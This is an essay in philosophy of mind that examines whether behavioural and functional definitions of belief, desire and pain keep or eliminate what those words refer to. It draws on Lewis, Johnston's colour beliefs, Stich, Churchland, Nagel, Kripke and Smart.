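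Sellars makes Jones a forerunner of behaviourism in psychology, by which he means a policy of building new concepts to explain behaviour. He insists that this policy does not involve denying that people have thoughts or can report them. He also says it would be wrong to call our ordinary concepts of thoughts theoretical, although theorising helps to explain how they work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he gave a separate account of sensations that emphasised their intrinsic character more.

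Lewis borrows the story and agrees that it is a myth. He calls it a good myth if mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true. His evidence is that the platitudes seem true by definition and that many intelligent people have found Ryle's view plausible. This evidence is weak, as he more or less admits by saying that he hasn't tested the hypothesis. That fire is hot also seems undeniable to everyone, and that may be only because everyone learned it early.

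A more common complaint, which is easier to answer, is that people don't *infer* their own toothaches, as they would if a toothache were something in a theory. But a theory can give a word its meaning without making the thing it names remote or doubtful. X was a name in the detective's theory, and he turned out to be Plum, whom the household presumably knew already.

### The madman and the Martian

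The toy theory assumes that the same state has the same causal role in everyone. In a 1980 article Lewis imagined two creatures who don't fit this assumption. One is a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain helps him concentrate on mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want it to stop. The other is a Martian who dislikes pain as much as we do and reacts to it the same way, but has a different kind of body. Bionity's *Mad pain and Martian pain* describes his "hydraulic mind", in which pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet.

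Lewis wanted to say that the madman and the Martian could both be in pain. If pain is whatever state plays the usual role in the creature that has it, the Martian is in pain but the madman isn't, whereas if pain is a certain state of the human brain, the madman is in pain but the Martian isn't. Lewis therefore proposed that a state plays a role *for a population*. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in human beings generally, and the Martian because he is in the state that plays it in Martians. Similarly, the emergency number is 999 in Britain and 911 in the United States, and a man in London who rings 999 to order a pizza has still rung the emergency number.

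Coelho agrees with Lewis about the Martian but not about the madman, who does nothing that people in pain do. Lewis needs only a brain scan and some knowledge of other people to judge that the madman is in pain. When asked whether the madman's state really *hurts*, Lewis answers that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing. Critics accuse him of forgetting that pain is a feeling, but he replies "we deny none of that!" in the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983).

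The same is true of beliefs and desires. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis considers a man called Karl, who might want fame and think himself a fool even though nothing in his own conduct would lead anyone to say so. Karl has these attitudes if he is in the states that amount to them in people generally.

*Naming the Colours* gives a parallel case about colour, in which a purple people eater hypnotises everyone who looks at it, so that it always looks brown. Lewis says that it is still purple, because its surface has the property that makes other purple things look purple. The same reply should work for Johnston's shy chameleon. While it sits in the dark, its skin has the property that makes leaves look green, whatever it would do if someone came to look.

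It is odd, though, that whether a man is in pain should depend on other people. Suppose he is in a state that has the causal role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. If a plague killed the majority, he would apparently stop being in pain and start being hungry, though nothing in him had changed. Lewis can avoid that result because he counts past and future people, and many merely possible ones, as part of the population. But he must still let a man's pain depend on other people, because he relies on this to say that the madman is in pain.

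### Which platitudes, and which states?

Nobody has written out the platitudes, and any list would probably contain some mistakes, so Lewis asks only that *most* of them be true. If there were ten and at least eight had to be true, a set of states could qualify in 56 ways, by fitting all ten or all but one or two. He concedes in *Naming the Colours* that there is no sharp way to tell what belongs to an unwritten theory, but he expects the resulting vagueness to be mild.

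Even a single platitude can be hard to state precisely. Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, distinguishes "people in pain usually act as if they are in pain" from "people who act as if they are in pain usually are". An actor who plays dying soldiers every night could fit the first but not the second. Elliott thinks we rely on the first to predict what people will do and the second to work out what they feel, so a good definition should include both.

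It is more serious if several states fit the theory, as they do with the umbrella theory. Dark clouds cause activity in the visual part of Ann's brain before they cause any belief, and that activity, together with her desire, also leads her to take an umbrella. So both the activity and the belief fit *x*. Adding the platitude that hearing a forecast of rain tends to cause the same belief would rule out the visual activity. A longer theory is less likely to fit several things, but more likely to fit nothing.

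At first Lewis held that a word names nothing if two things fit its description equally well, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. By 1997 he thought the word fails to refer only if the two things are very different. If they are much alike, it refers to one or the other, but it is not settled which.

Elliott argues that Lewis's treatment of the madman allows far too many candidates. Imagine six mice with five neurons each, each neuron of type *a* or type *b*. Mouse 1 has five *a*s, mouse 2 has four, and so on down to mouse 6, which has none. The mice with mostly *a*s behave one way and those with mostly *b*s behave another. The obvious theory is that mice 1, 2 and 3 share one mental state and mice 4, 5 and 6 share another.

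But Lewis has to allow exceptions, or there could be no madmen. Suppose he allows one in each group. Then the theory fits just as well if we put mouse 6 with mice 1 and 2, as a mad member of their group, and mouse 3 with mice 4 and 5. A similar swap is possible for every mouse, so nothing settles which state any of them is in. There are billions of human beings, so one more exception makes no difference to what is typical. Elliott concludes that, as Lewis left the theory, almost anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires.

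Elliott doesn't think this refutes role definitions, and considers two repairs. One is to prefer whichever grouping has the fewest exceptions, but that would always reclassify the madman as a sane person in some other state. The other is to prefer natural groupings. "Having mostly *a*-type neurons" is a natural property of a mouse, while "having at least four *a*-type neurons or none" looks contrived. This seems right for the mice, but after a brain injury, a region that normally handles one sense may take over another, and a strict preference for natural groupings might then imply that a patient who sees perfectly well isn't seeing. Elliott suggests balancing the two preferences, though he doubts that anyone can say precisely what makes one brain state more natural than another.

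## When a definition keeps a word's referent and when it removes it

In the 1780s Lavoisier disputed other chemists' beliefs that water was an element and that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. He argued that water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and that burning things took in oxygen from the air. Chemists came to agree with him on both points. They concluded that phlogiston does not exist, but nobody concluded that water does not exist.

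A word can lose its referent even when people could point to the things they used it for. Seventeenth-century courts tried particular women as witches, and everyone in the village knew these women, but we now say that none of them was a witch because none had magic powers. People could also point to water, but we didn't conclude that water doesn't exist when we learned that it is a compound, because a compound can still be what fills the rivers.

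Suppose we define "witch" as a woman whom her neighbours tend to blame when their cows die. Many women met that definition, and anyone could have checked who did, but nobody who feared witches would have accepted that this showed witches existed. Critics of behaviourism suspect that behavioural definitions of "believes" and "wants" likewise keep the words but change what they refer to. The lemon comparison can't answer these critics without a test that distinguishes definitions that keep a word's referent from those that replace it.

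Phlogiston is a less clear case than witches. Hasok Chang, who defends the everyday concept of acidity, also thinks that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. The theory explained why metals are alike by saying that they are all rich in phlogiston, and chemists now explain much of that likeness by the electrons that metals share and readily lose. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that the theory got some of the world's causal structure right and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring to something. An obvious candidate is "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for a gas he made in 1774. The gas was oxygen, and although Priestley was badly wrong in thinking it was air without phlogiston, it is hard to believe that his name for it referred to nothing.

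### Five beliefs about canary yellow

The test that the comparison needs comes from the philosophy of colour. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, asks which beliefs about a colour are core beliefs, meaning that if they were false it would be unclear what the word was about. He lists five candidates for canary yellow:

- **Paradigms.** Some of the things people take as standard examples of canary yellow, such as certain canaries, are canary yellow.
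- **Explanation.** A thing's being canary yellow sometimes causes people to have the experience of seeing canary yellow.
- **Unity.** Canary yellow has, by its nature, its own place among the shades. It is not a shade of blue, for example.
- **Availability.** People can be justified in believing that a thing is canary yellow just by looking at it.
- **Revelation.** An ordinary experience of seeing canary yellow fully reveals the nature of the colour.

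Revelation is the strangest of these. Bertrand Russell accepted it, writing that when he sees a shade he knows the colour itself "perfectly and completely", even if he could still learn many more truths about it.

Johnston argues that, given what science has found out about vision, Revelation and Explanation can't both be true. Only three kinds of property are serious candidates for causing the experience: the fine structure of the canary's surface, the way it reflects light and its power to look yellow to people. If Explanation is true, canary yellow must be one of these. If Revelation is also true, looking at the bird must tell us everything about the nature of that property. But nobody can learn the fine structure of a feather, or what its way of reflecting light is, just by seeing yellow.

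The power to look yellow is harder to rule out. Johnston once felt sick after eating an apricot during a rough sea crossing. He thinks that once he attributed his nausea to a power in apricots to sicken him on rough seas, he knew the whole nature of that power, although he knew nothing about the chemistry behind it. Perhaps looking at a canary can similarly reveal its power to look yellow, but its yellow doesn't look like a power. The swirling colours on a compact disc do look like powers, because they visibly change as the viewer moves, whereas the canary's yellow seems to stay the same when the viewer moves or the light changes. So if experience fully reveals the nature of yellow, yellow isn't a power to affect viewers.

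If all five beliefs have to be true, canaries are not yellow and neither are lemons. Johnston says it would be a fallacy, typical of eliminativists, to conclude that they are not *really* yellow. He thinks insisting on all five is just using the most demanding of several conceptions of colour, even if it sounds like speaking strictly. There are many legitimate ways to decide which beliefs are core, so the interesting question is how many must be true for the word to apply. He would give up Revelation, and thinks a property that fits the other four could still deserve the name "canary yellow".

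Other philosophers reject any compromise. Galen Strawson holds that colour words stand for properties whose whole nature experience can reveal, so anyone who gives up Revelation has stopped talking about colours. David Hilbert thinks that philosophers have imposed something very like Revelation on common sense, in which case ordinary people can give it up without changing their beliefs about colour. Strawson and Hilbert disagree partly about what ordinary people believe, which can be investigated by asking ordinary people.

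### What people say about colour

Roberts and Schmidtke (2019), in *Folk Core Beliefs about Color*, gave people three statements for each of Johnston's five beliefs and asked how far they agreed on a scale from 1 to 10. The first experiment had 333 participants, most of them students at the University of Warwick. The researchers excluded 16 who had studied philosophy and 17 who failed an attention check, for instance by agreeing that a circle is a type of animal, which left 300. The second experiment recruited 327 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and also kept 300. Their median age was 35, compared with 20 in the first experiment. The second experiment also included the opposite of every statement, such as "No tomatoes are red", because people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever they read.

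The table gives the median score for each belief and the percentage of people who scored 6 or more, which counts as agreement.

| Belief | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigms | 9.0 (94%) | 9.7 (100%) |
| Unity | 8.0 (87%) | 7.3 (90%) |
| Availability | 7.3 (82%) | 8.2 (91%) |
| Revelation | 7.0 (78%) | 7.2 (79%) |
| Explanation | 6.7 (66%) | 6.3 (59%) |

Most people agreed with all five, which suggests that Revelation is more than a philosopher's invention. People agreed least with Explanation, which is awkward for Johnston, who gives up Revelation to keep it. Roberts and Schmidtke suggest that philosophers might consider giving up Explanation instead.

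The answers to individual statements make that advice less persuasive. In the second experiment, 68 per cent agreed that a liquid's colour at least sometimes "causally explains" why it looks that colour, and 47 per cent agreed that it never does. These add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent agreed with both, though the two statements may have named different colours. These people probably weren't sure what "causally explains" meant.

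Some of the support for Revelation also came from a statement that is easy to accept. Ninety-four per cent agreed that when we look at, say, a yellow object, we perceive the characteristic of the object that is yellow. Hilbert could agree too, because agreeing doesn't commit him to the view that we perceive everything about that characteristic. The statement closest to Russell's view was that people can get a complete understanding of what a colour is by seeing something of that colour, like a dress. Seventy-two per cent agreed with it, but 40 per cent agreed with the opposite.

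A belief isn't core just because nearly everyone holds it. Nearly everyone believes that lemons grow on trees, but if a laboratory grew one in a tank, it would still be a lemon. To find out whether a belief is core, researchers would have to ask people what they would say if the belief turned out to be false. Roberts and Schmidtke admit this, and say they avoided such questions because they would have been more complicated.

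Adams and Hansen, in *The Myth of the Common Sense Conception of Color*, doubt that there is one ordinary conception of colour. They describe two earlier studies of whether people think an object's colour depends on who is looking at it. In one, 47 per cent of the answers fitted the view that it does, while in the other 72 per cent of people said that it does not. One person's answers can also vary with the example. A lorry driver looks in a side mirror and sees somebody in a red Santa Claus outfit. Most people would probably say that the outfit is still red in the dark, but surely the mirror is not.

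Adams and Hansen also argue that Explanation and Unity depend on modern ideas. Aristotle thought that understanding what produces a thing requires understanding its purpose, so he would not have meant what Johnston means by "cause". This shows that theories of causes have changed, but an ancient Greek who had never heard any such theory might still have thought that a crocus looked yellow because it was yellow. In any case, they find it hard to dispute that people now accept Paradigms and Unity, and Paradigms matters most to someone who says that lemons are yellow.

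Byrne and Hilbert would rather ignore how people use words. Biologists who study digestion don't care that people count Olestra, a synthetic cooking oil with no nutritional value, as food but don't count beer. This is sensible for biologists, but it won't help a behaviourist accused of denying that people have wants. The accusation is about the ordinary word, so a defender has to say something about what people ordinarily think wanting is.

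### Imperfect deservers of a name

Lewis accepts Johnston's approach. He says properties that fit most of what people believe about colours may be "imperfect deservers of the name" and still deserve it well enough. In the same way, a chess set can lose a pawn and still be a chess set, though not if only one pawn is left.

Lewis thinks it goes too far to say that colours don't exist, that nobody can detect them, that they are never properties of material things, that they vanish in the dark, or that a surface has different colours for different observers. Rejecting the last claim rules out Cohen's view, on which two people who disagree about pure green are both right. The survey's respondents would probably side with Lewis, since 98 per cent in the second experiment agreed that something entirely one colour can't be entirely another at the same time.

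Lewis calls the existence of colours a "Moorean fact", after G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had hands than of any philosophical argument to the contrary. If someone denies that colours exist, Lewis thinks the most credible explanation is that a philosophical or scientific error has misled them.

Many people would find it at least as certain that they have beliefs, but Moore's kind of certainty is more trustworthy when the claim says less. Villagers were certain about witches, and Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, points out that people once thought they could simply see that a sphere of stars turns around the Earth every day. The stars do appear to move across the sky, but there is no sphere. Such certainty is good evidence that "yellow" marks some real difference between lemons and limes, but not that experience reveals the nature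 of that difference. Similarly, it may be beyond reasonable doubt that Ann believes it will rain, even if there is reasonable doubt about what sort of thing her belief is.

### Candidate core beliefs about belief

There is no agreed list of core beliefs about belief. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon proposed in 1990 that people ordinarily take beliefs to be separate states that have meaning and help cause other beliefs and actions. Stich recalls in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that Andy Clark disagreed with part of this and added that a genuine believer must grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life. It also seems obvious that beliefs can be false and that people usually know what they believe. The table tests a dispositional definition against five candidates.

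| Candidate core belief | Does a dispositional definition keep it? |
|---|---|
| Beliefs help to cause actions | Not on Ryle's view. On Stalnaker's, only if dispositions can be causes |
| Beliefs have content, as Ann's is about rain | Yes, if her choices settle what it is |
| Beliefs can be false | Yes |
| Beliefs are separate states | Only in part |
| People usually know what they believe | Not necessarily |

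Falsehood is the easiest feature of belief to account for, because Stalnaker's definition allows for mistakes such as Ann's about the bag with the tripod. The definition also gives her beliefs content, since it refers to what would have to be true for her actions to satisfy her desires. Cal is still a problem for this account of content, because he makes all the same choices as Ann but expects different weather.

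It is less clear that dispositions can cause anything. Lewis discusses a similar worry about colour. If yellow is a disposition to reflect light, the microscopic structure of the lemon's skin seems to do all the causing, and its colour seems to cause nothing. He thinks that denying that colours cause colour experiences would go seriously against common sense. He replies that we were speaking loosely when we called properties causes. If he is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether the disposition or the brain state is the real cause, and a defender of dispositional definitions may not have to follow Ryle in denying that beliefs and wants cause actions.

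Ramsey, Stich and Garon illustrate the separateness of beliefs with the example of Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he could have drawn this conclusion from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. On a dispositional definition he has two beliefs, since he could lose one and keep the other. But he would have reached the same conclusion from either, so his dispositions may not determine which he used.

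Clark suggests that a belief caused an inference if the person would not have made the inference without it. Stich replies that this test fails for Clouseau. Even if Clouseau thought only of the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion if he had lacked the belief about the train.

Beliefs might not be separate if human memory works like the connectionist networks that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had in mind. These computer models can store many pieces of information across the same set of connections, so that no single part of the network holds the record that the hotel is closed. If human memory did work that way, it would still be odd to say that Clouseau had never believed that the hotel was closed. Most people would probably say that beliefs are less separate than they had thought, which suggests that the belief that they are separate is not a core one.

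People's knowledge of their own beliefs does not seem to be core either. *In Defence of "Belief"* (Lanman 2008) describes research on how people interpret ambiguous stories about God's actions. Their unspoken assumptions about how agents, space and time work influenced their interpretations much more than the religious beliefs they professed. Psychologists call these assumptions "implicit beliefs", and readers understand the term even though people may not know they have such beliefs. So, like Revelation, this candidate can be dropped without losing the word.

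Lanman defines a belief as a state of a cognitive system that holds information as true in producing further thought and behaviour. This definition keeps content and causation but doesn't mention consciousness. *Leaving belief behind* warns that theorists who give the word "some quite different meaning" are not properly talking about beliefs, but Lanman's meaning doesn't seem different enough for that. A definition on which beliefs never helped cause what people do might well be different enough. Causation therefore has the best claim to be core among the features that a dispositional definition puts in doubt.

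### Watson, Churchland and Stich against belief

Critics who say that behaviourists deny beliefs are right about John B. Watson, but he did so by telling psychologists to do without beliefs, not by defining them. According to Lanman, Watson wanted psychologists to predict reactions from stimuli, or infer stimuli from reactions, without mentioning inner states, because nobody can observe such states directly. Lanman answers that physicists can't observe quarks directly either, but they learn about them from their effects, as psychologists learn what babies expect by watching their eyes and faces. Watson's argument is at best a reason to leave beliefs out of laboratory research.

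Churchland has better arguments. He thinks everyday psychology is a theory, with rough laws such as that anyone who fears something wants it not to be so. He compares believing *that it will rain* with having a mass *of two kilograms*, because the laws of everyday psychology rely on relations between propositions in the way that physical laws rely on relations between numbers. A theory can be false, and he thinks this one probably is, because it doesn't explain sleep, mental illness, how memory works or how someone manages to hit a moving car with a snowball. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and its main change has been a retreat, since people once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. It also doesn't fit with the rest of science, whereas biology, chemistry and physics fit together well.

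Some of these failures count for little. A theory can fail to explain sleep without saying anything false about it, just as a railway timetable can be accurate without explaining engines. Churchland agrees that these failures don't yet show that the theory is false. *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* gives the natural reply that the everyday principles need only be largely correct and can still be improved. The lack of fit with the rest of science is more worrying, but it may mean only that nobody has yet worked out the connections.

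Churchland's most important argument is about definitions. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Suppose an alchemist had responded to modern chemistry by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" was only a disposition to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other things in the same state. Plenty of things have that disposition, so alchemy would be safe. Phlogiston could be saved just as easily, by letting "full of phlogiston" mean "likely to burn". Churchland calls this kind of defence "a smokescreen for the preservation of error and confusion". He is attacking role definitions, but the argument works at least as well against purely dispositional ones. If this method can save anything, the fact that it saves beliefs is no reason to think they exist.

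Some words can be honestly defined by a disposition. "Flammable" means "likely to burn", and the word survived Lavoisier because its meaning never included an explanation of why things burn. Defining "full of phlogiston" the same way would be a cheat, because that phrase does include an explanation. Ryle thought that "believes" was like "flammable". In Sellars's story, Jones invents thoughts to explain why people act intelligently in silence, so words for thoughts are more like "phlogiston", except that Jones's theory may be true. Whether beliefs cause actions matters so much because the answer helps to decide between these two views.

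In the early 1980s Stich argued that what counts as believing something is too vague, and varies too much with who is asking, to be useful to science. For instance, a three-year-old says that her father is a doctor but thinks that doctors are people with white coats. Her grandmother may say that she believes he is a doctor, and a psychologist may say that she doesn't. Stich suggested that if the best science of the mind doesn't mention beliefs, we have good reason to think that there aren't any. But things can exist even if a science has no use for the category they belong to. Weeds exist although botanists have no use for the category, and lemons can be yellow although physicists have little use for Byrne and Hilbert's grouping of reflectances.

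### What "lemon" refers to

By 1991 Stich had decided that the usual argument for eliminativism had a gap. If everyday psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, people may only be wrong about them. To conclude from these errors that there are no beliefs, an eliminativist also needs a theory of reference.

On a description theory, a word refers to whatever fits all or most of what people say about its referent. On a causal theory, it refers to the thing somebody originally gave that name, which other speakers then passed on. Stich illustrates the difference with Jonah. Suppose that the biblical story grew out of tall tales about a man who never went near a whale, and that by coincidence somebody else survived for three days inside a great fish. "Jonah" then refers to the survivor on a description theory, but to the man the tales were originally about on a causal theory. The causal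 theory's answer seems right to most people.

In *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970), Putnam argues that a description such as "yellow and tart with a certain kind of peel" is not enough to define "lemon". A lemon that stays green because of some abnormality is still a lemon. Putnam also rejects defining a lemon as a member of a kind whose *normal* members are yellow and tart, because we might have been growing diseased lemons all along without knowing that healthy ones are blue. The blue ones would then be lemons, and so would the yellow ones we make lemonade from. Or some gas in the atmosphere might change the colour of every lemon, and nobody would say that lemons had ceased to exist.

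A defender of descriptions could revise the definition to say that lemons belong to a kind whose normal members people *believe*, or once believed, to be yellow and tart. Putnam responds with a case in which people thousands of years ago knew of no lemons. The only oranges they knew were a few abnormal ones that looked and tasted just like lemons, and they thought all oranges were like that. Under the revised definition, every orange today would be a lemon.

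Putnam concludes that "lemon" has no definition of this sort. It names a natural kind, a class whose members share some underlying nature, and being yellow and tart are only characteristics that people associate with it. Scientists have to discover the underlying nature, which he suggests is chromosomes in the case of lemons. He also gives the example of acids, whose underlying nature is that they give up protons. Philosophers often credit this approach to Putnam and Saul Kripke, but Hacking argues in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* that they shared little more than a starting point.

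William Lycan, whom Stich quotes, thinks that "belief" works like "lemon". In his view, it refers to a natural kind that we only dimly understand, probably some inner state that carries information, and psychologists will have to find out what that state is like. He is willing to give up large parts of what people ordinarily say about beliefs without concluding that there are none. Suppose brain research showed that beliefs are not separate, that people seldom know their own, and that beliefs cause much less of what we do than we think. Someone who accepts the description theory might say that there are no beliefs, while Lycan could agree with them on every fact about the brain and still say that beliefs exist and we were wrong about them.

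On the causal theory, "belief" refers to whatever inner state causes the behaviour, as "polio" refers to the disease that causes the symptoms. Ann's belief is then not her tendency to take umbrellas. So someone who uses Putnam's account of "lemon" to show that beliefs exist can't also use it to show that beliefs are dispositions to behave.

Stich thinks both theories go wrong if taken too far. If a few mistakes in a theory were enough to show that the things it describes don't exist, almost nothing would exist, because nearly every theory contains mistakes. But if mistakes never mattered, we could say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen, and that earlier chemists were wrong about many of its properties, including which way it moves during burning. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao tries to combine the two theories by fixing what a word refers to with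 a causal description that remains true when the wider theory changes. Such a description has to mention the experimental conditions in which people used the word. That could explain how Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to the gas in his apparatus without committing anyone to phlogiston.

Stich once hoped for a compromise too, but came to doubt that there is any correct answer about whether the words of a badly mistaken theory refer to anything. He invites people to imagine giving up one part after another of a theory they accept, asking each time whether its words still refer. Most people who try this, he reports, soon have no idea what to say. He thinks a theory of reference can only describe people's judgements about such cases, so if they have no judgements there is nothing to describe. He concludes that if everyday psychology is as bad as eliminativists think, the claim that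 there are no beliefs is neither true nor false. He admits that he lacks the data for a really persuasive defence of this.

Stich adds that an answer wouldn't matter much even if there were one. Philosophers could invent a slightly different relation between words and things, called reference*, and say that "belief" refers* to something even if it doesn't refer. He sees no reason to care about the relation we happen to have.

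That goes too far for a critic like Blanshard, who wants to know whether behaviourists agree with him when they say that people want things. But Stich's argument makes it less useful to accuse behaviourists vaguely of denying that beliefs exist. It is more informative to ask them which ordinary beliefs about belief they reject, and Ryle, Stalnaker and Watson would give different answers. If everyday psychology is largely correct, the hard cases that Stich describes may never arise.

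### Does denying beliefs refute itself?

Many people think eliminativists can be answered much more quickly. If Churchland believes his own claim that there are no beliefs, he is wrong. If he doesn't, his words don't express a belief, and the objectors say that words expressing no belief or intention are just noise, which can't be true.

Churchland replies that this argument relies on a theory of meaning that assumes there are beliefs. Eliminativists reject that theory along with the beliefs. He borrows a comparison from Patricia Churchland, set in the seventeenth century, when people thought that living things contained a vital spirit. Someone denies that this spirit exists. A critic answers that if this is true, the speaker has no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words are meaningless noise. The critic's answer doesn't prove that vital spirit exists, because it assumes that nothing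 can be alive without one, which the speaker denies.

The reply shows that eliminativists need not contradict themselves. But while biologists can now say what being alive involves without mentioning vital spirit, Churchland has no comparable account of what it is to assert something sincerely without believing it, and he can only sketch how people might live without the idea of belief. He estimates that the roughly 200 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain can carry at least 200 million bits of information a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. He suggests that people might stop using sentences altogether if implants linked their brains in the same way. Even if they did, they might still have beliefs, as many people think dogs do.

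Someone who defines belief by dispositions can consistently say that he has beliefs. Ryle could say that he believed his own theory, because he was disposed to assert it, defend it and draw conclusions from it. Blanshard argued that a behaviourist who accepts cocaine at the dentist contradicts himself in a similar way. But a behaviourist about wanting can admit that he wants to avert the pain, since he accepts the cocaine and would complain if the dentist took it away. This leaves only Blanshard's objection about the pain itself.

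## Whether the comparison holds for sensations

Even if wanting the cocaine is nothing more than accepting it, Blanshard's patient also has a painful toothache. Critics think the lemon comparison doesn't help with the pain. "Sour" can mean the sensation, the juice's power to produce it, or the chemistry behind that power. Chemists explained the power and the chemistry, and they could leave out the sensation because it occurs in the taster, not in the lemon. But a behaviourist can't leave the feeling out of a definition of the patient's pain on those grounds, because the patient is the one who feels it.

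Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, remarks that every philosopher who hopes to reduce the mind has a favourite analogy from modern science, such as lightning or genes. He thinks they all ignore the same difference. When chemists describe a substance, they can deal with how it looks and tastes "by explaining them as effects on the minds of human observers". This is impossible when the effects on the mind are what we want to describe. The relocation objection, as we might call it, has four steps:

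1. Scientists found out what sourness, heat and yellowness are in physical terms by setting aside how they taste, feel and look.
2. They could do this because the taste, the feel and the look are effects on observers and were not what they were trying to explain.
3. When the thing to explain is a sensation, how it feels is exactly what needs explaining, so nobody can set it aside.
4. So success with sourness, heat and yellowness is no reason to expect that anyone can define sensations in physical or behavioural terms.

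The objection doesn't depend on Galileo's view that yellow exists only in the mind. Even if Byrne and Hilbert are right that lemons have been yellow all along, a lemon's reflectance leaves out what it is like to see one. Biologists have also studied the taster, and can trace the effect of acid from a channel in a taste cell to a nerve that leads towards the brain. This helps to explain when people will taste something sour, but not why activity in the cell and nerve feels like anything.

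An example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* shows the difference, although he used it for another purpose. He imagines stones and plants with patches that hurt anyone who touches them. People would talk about the pain-patches on a leaf much as they now talk about red patches. A chemist could define "pain-patch" by the patches' chemical composition without denying that leaves have pain-patches. But the chemist would have defined something about leaves, and that definition would not explain what pain is.

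Nagel's example is the bat, which navigates by the echoes of its shrieks. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth, but this only shows what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, and Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat. He contrasts the bat's experience with lightning, which a Martian scientist without eyesight could understand, because lightning is more than the way it looks. It is hard to say what would be left of the bat's experience without the bat's point of view.

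Nagel concludes only that nobody yet understands how sensations could be physical, not that they are non-physical. In a later comment, he complains that a critic has misread him as saying that we can know nothing about a bat's experience, and says that he had hoped for discoveries about it.

### Heat that nobody feels

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether one thing could exist without another. Philosophers who identify pain with a brain state often compare this to identifying heat with the motion of molecules. Their stock example of the brain state is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. He holds that if heat is molecular motion, neither could exist without the other, because nothing can exist without itself. Yet it does seem that heat might have turned out to be something else.

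Kripke explains why it seems that there could have been molecular motion without heat. Molecules could have moved without giving anyone the sensation we get from hot things, for instance if the planet's inhabitants had had different nerves. It is easy to confuse that world, where heat exists but nobody feels it, with one where there is motion but no heat.

It also seems that C-fibres could fire without any pain. The same explanation would be that they could fire without anyone feeling it *as* pain. But if nobody feels any pain, there isn't any, so we have described the possibility we were trying to explain away. Kripke puts the point in terms of God's work at the creation. To make heat, God needs only to set molecules moving, and a fire will be hot with nobody near it. Making people feel it as heat is an extra job. If God makes C-fibres fire, there seems to be an extra job too, which is to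 make creatures feel the firing as pain and not as a tickle, as warmth or as nothing. But this extra job is making the pain, so if there really is such a job, the pain and the firing are two different things.

A behavioural definition of pain faces the same difficulty. If pain were a tendency to groan and ask for cocaine, God could make pain just by making creatures with that tendency. Putnam's example of people who suffer without showing it, and Block's of people who pretend perfectly, give some reason to doubt this.

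Kripke's argument is strong against the comparison with heat and weaker as a proof that pain is not physical. He says that the failure of the usual explanation doesn't show that no other will work. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* rejects even the contrast between pain and heat, arguing that pain seems different only because we tend to attribute a different kind of property to it. One way to support this would be to find pains that nobody feels. Moore mentions people who are badly hurt in battle or sport and report no pain until later. If they were in pain all along, pain can exist unfelt, as heat can. It seems more natural to say that they had a wound all along and the pain came afterwards, though some may have felt pain and been too busy to attend to it.

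"Heat" names the cause of a sensation and "pain" names a sensation. People could have used the words differently, but this would not remove the relocation objection. The American philosopher John Searle thinks that consciousness is irreducible and that this is a "trivial" result of our "definitional practices". *Searle on consciousness and dualism* argues that holding both views rests on an equivocation. Suppose doctors agreed to use "pain" for the firing of C-fibres, whether or not the patient felt anything. There could then be unfelt pain, and a physical definition of "pain" would be as harmless as one of "heat". But the doctors would soon need another word for what their patients were complaining about, and the relocation objection would apply to that word.

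Kripke has a separate objection to role definitions. If a brain state is a pain only because of its usual causes and effects, then it could have existed without being a pain, just as Benjamin Franklin could have existed without inventing bifocals. Kripke finds it "self-evidently absurd" that the pain he has now could have existed without being a mental state. Lewis can answer that "pain" is a word for whatever state has certain causes and effects, so that state might not have been pain, just as 999 might not have been the emergency number. They disagree about whether "pain" is a word of this kind.

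### Smart's after-image

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart had already tried to answer an objection of this kind in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), which argues that sensations are brain processes in the same sense that lightning is an electric discharge. Smart imagines reporting an after-image, the patch of colour that lingers after a bright light, which is yellowish at the edge and orange in the middle. A critic can object that he is reporting a quality, a certain yellowish orange, that no description of the brain includes.

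Smart replies that the report is much less specific than it seems. It means, roughly, that something is going on in him like what goes on when he is awake with his eyes open and there is an orange in front of him in good light. This wording leaves open whether the something is happening in a brain or in a soul. A man who says someone is in the room may be talking about the doctor, even if he has never heard of doctors. In the same way, a peasant who knows nothing about brains may be reporting a brain process. Smart also denies that anything in his head is orange. The experience of seeing green wallpaper can't itself be green, and likewise a surgeon who finds nothing orange in Smart's brain hasn't missed anything.

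J. J. C. Smart defines colours by what people do, without mentioning how things look to them. To call something red is to say, roughly, that a normal person wouldn't easily pick it out of a clump of geranium petals but would pick it out of a clump of lettuce leaves. On this definition, a lemon is yellow because it is hard to pick out, by colour, from a heap of bananas and easy to pick out from a heap of limes. A behaviourist who thinks that yellow is a power needs a behavioural definition of this sort.

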